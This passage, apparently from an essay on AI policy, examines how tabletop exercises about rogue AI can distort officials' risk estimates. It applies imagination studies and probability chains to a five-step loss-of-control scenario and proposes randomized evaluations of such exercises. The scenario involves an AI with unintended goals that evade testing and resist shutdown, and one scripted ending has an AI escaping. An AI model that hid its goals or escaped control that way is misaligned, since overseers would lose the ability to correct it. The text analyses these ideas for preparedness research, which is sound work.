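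Imagining an event can have a similar effect even when it provides no new information. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reports in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. An official who spends two hours fighting a rogue AI in a tabletop exercise is also imagining an event, in much more detail.

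Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. An exercise about a power cut might therefore make harm from AI seem more likely, and one about an incomprehensible superintelligence might make it seem less so. Nobody seems to have tested this with officials.

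A chain of plausible events can be unlikely even if every link is likely. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen:

1. A company automates most of its AI research.
2. The result is a system far more capable than people.
3. The system has goals that its developers did not intend.
4. Tests fail to reveal those goals.
5. People cannot stop the system when it acts on them.

Suppose also that each step is 70% likely if the ones before it have happened. The chance that the first two steps both happen is 70% of 70%, or 49%, and the chance that all five happen is only 17%. Players may remember that nothing in the story seemed far-fetched and conclude that the ending is about 70% likely, which is about four times the actual chance.

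The calculation doesn't show that the danger is small. A 17% chance of catastrophe is slightly higher than the average estimate of extinction risk that AI researchers gave in 2023. Other routes may also lead to the same ending. If a second, independent route also had a 17% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 31%. A sceptic can misuse multiplication too, by splitting a story into more and more steps and still calling each one 70% likely. Ten such steps would give less than 3%.

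A leader can also have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk after hearing a story. Someone who thought loss of control was impossible because they couldn't imagine how it would happen learns something from a story that shows a realistic way it could. But it is a mistake to raise the estimate further because the story is exciting or detailed.

### Rehearsal, not prediction

Organisers can reply that an exercise is meant to test readiness, not predict events, just as a hospital can rehearse for a plane crash without predicting one. Smith and colleagues want governments to prepare plans because the effects of advanced AI are uncertain and policy will probably develop through crises. Their scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026. No attack on that scale happened then, but this doesn't count against the exercise, because the players still discovered that they couldn't say which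 machines the government could shut down.

This is a good defence of exercises as preparation, but it also means that nobody should use them as evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Players may do so anyway. A minister who has just spent an afternoon in an exercise about losing control of AI may give that risk more money than a more likely problem that has no exercise. Preparations that help in many kinds of crisis, such as backup communications, are easier to justify with an exercise than preparations for one particular scenario.

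A sound evaluation would ask players for their estimates before and after the exercise, as Kestin and Soares did with their Harvard audience, and compare the players with people who did not play. With 90 volunteer officials, for example, the organisers could randomly assign 30 to play, 30 to read the same background facts and 30 to wait. Everyone would answer the same questions beforehand, the next day and six months later. Some questions would be about facts, and others about dangers that did not appear in the game.

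To measure readiness, the evaluators could give all three groups a new crisis and have experts grade their decisions without knowing who had played. They could also check a year later whether the players' departments had written any of the plans the players had asked for. An exercise could succeed on these measures without changing anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

Organisers could also test how much players are reacting to the script by writing two endings, one in which the AI escapes and causes a disaster and one in which engineers notice the problem and shut it down. They would give every group the same facts and toss a coin to choose its ending. If players' estimates of the chance of losing control of AI rose from 10% to 25% after the disaster and fell from 10% to 5% after the shutdown, the 20-point gap would come from the ending and not from anything players had learned about AI.
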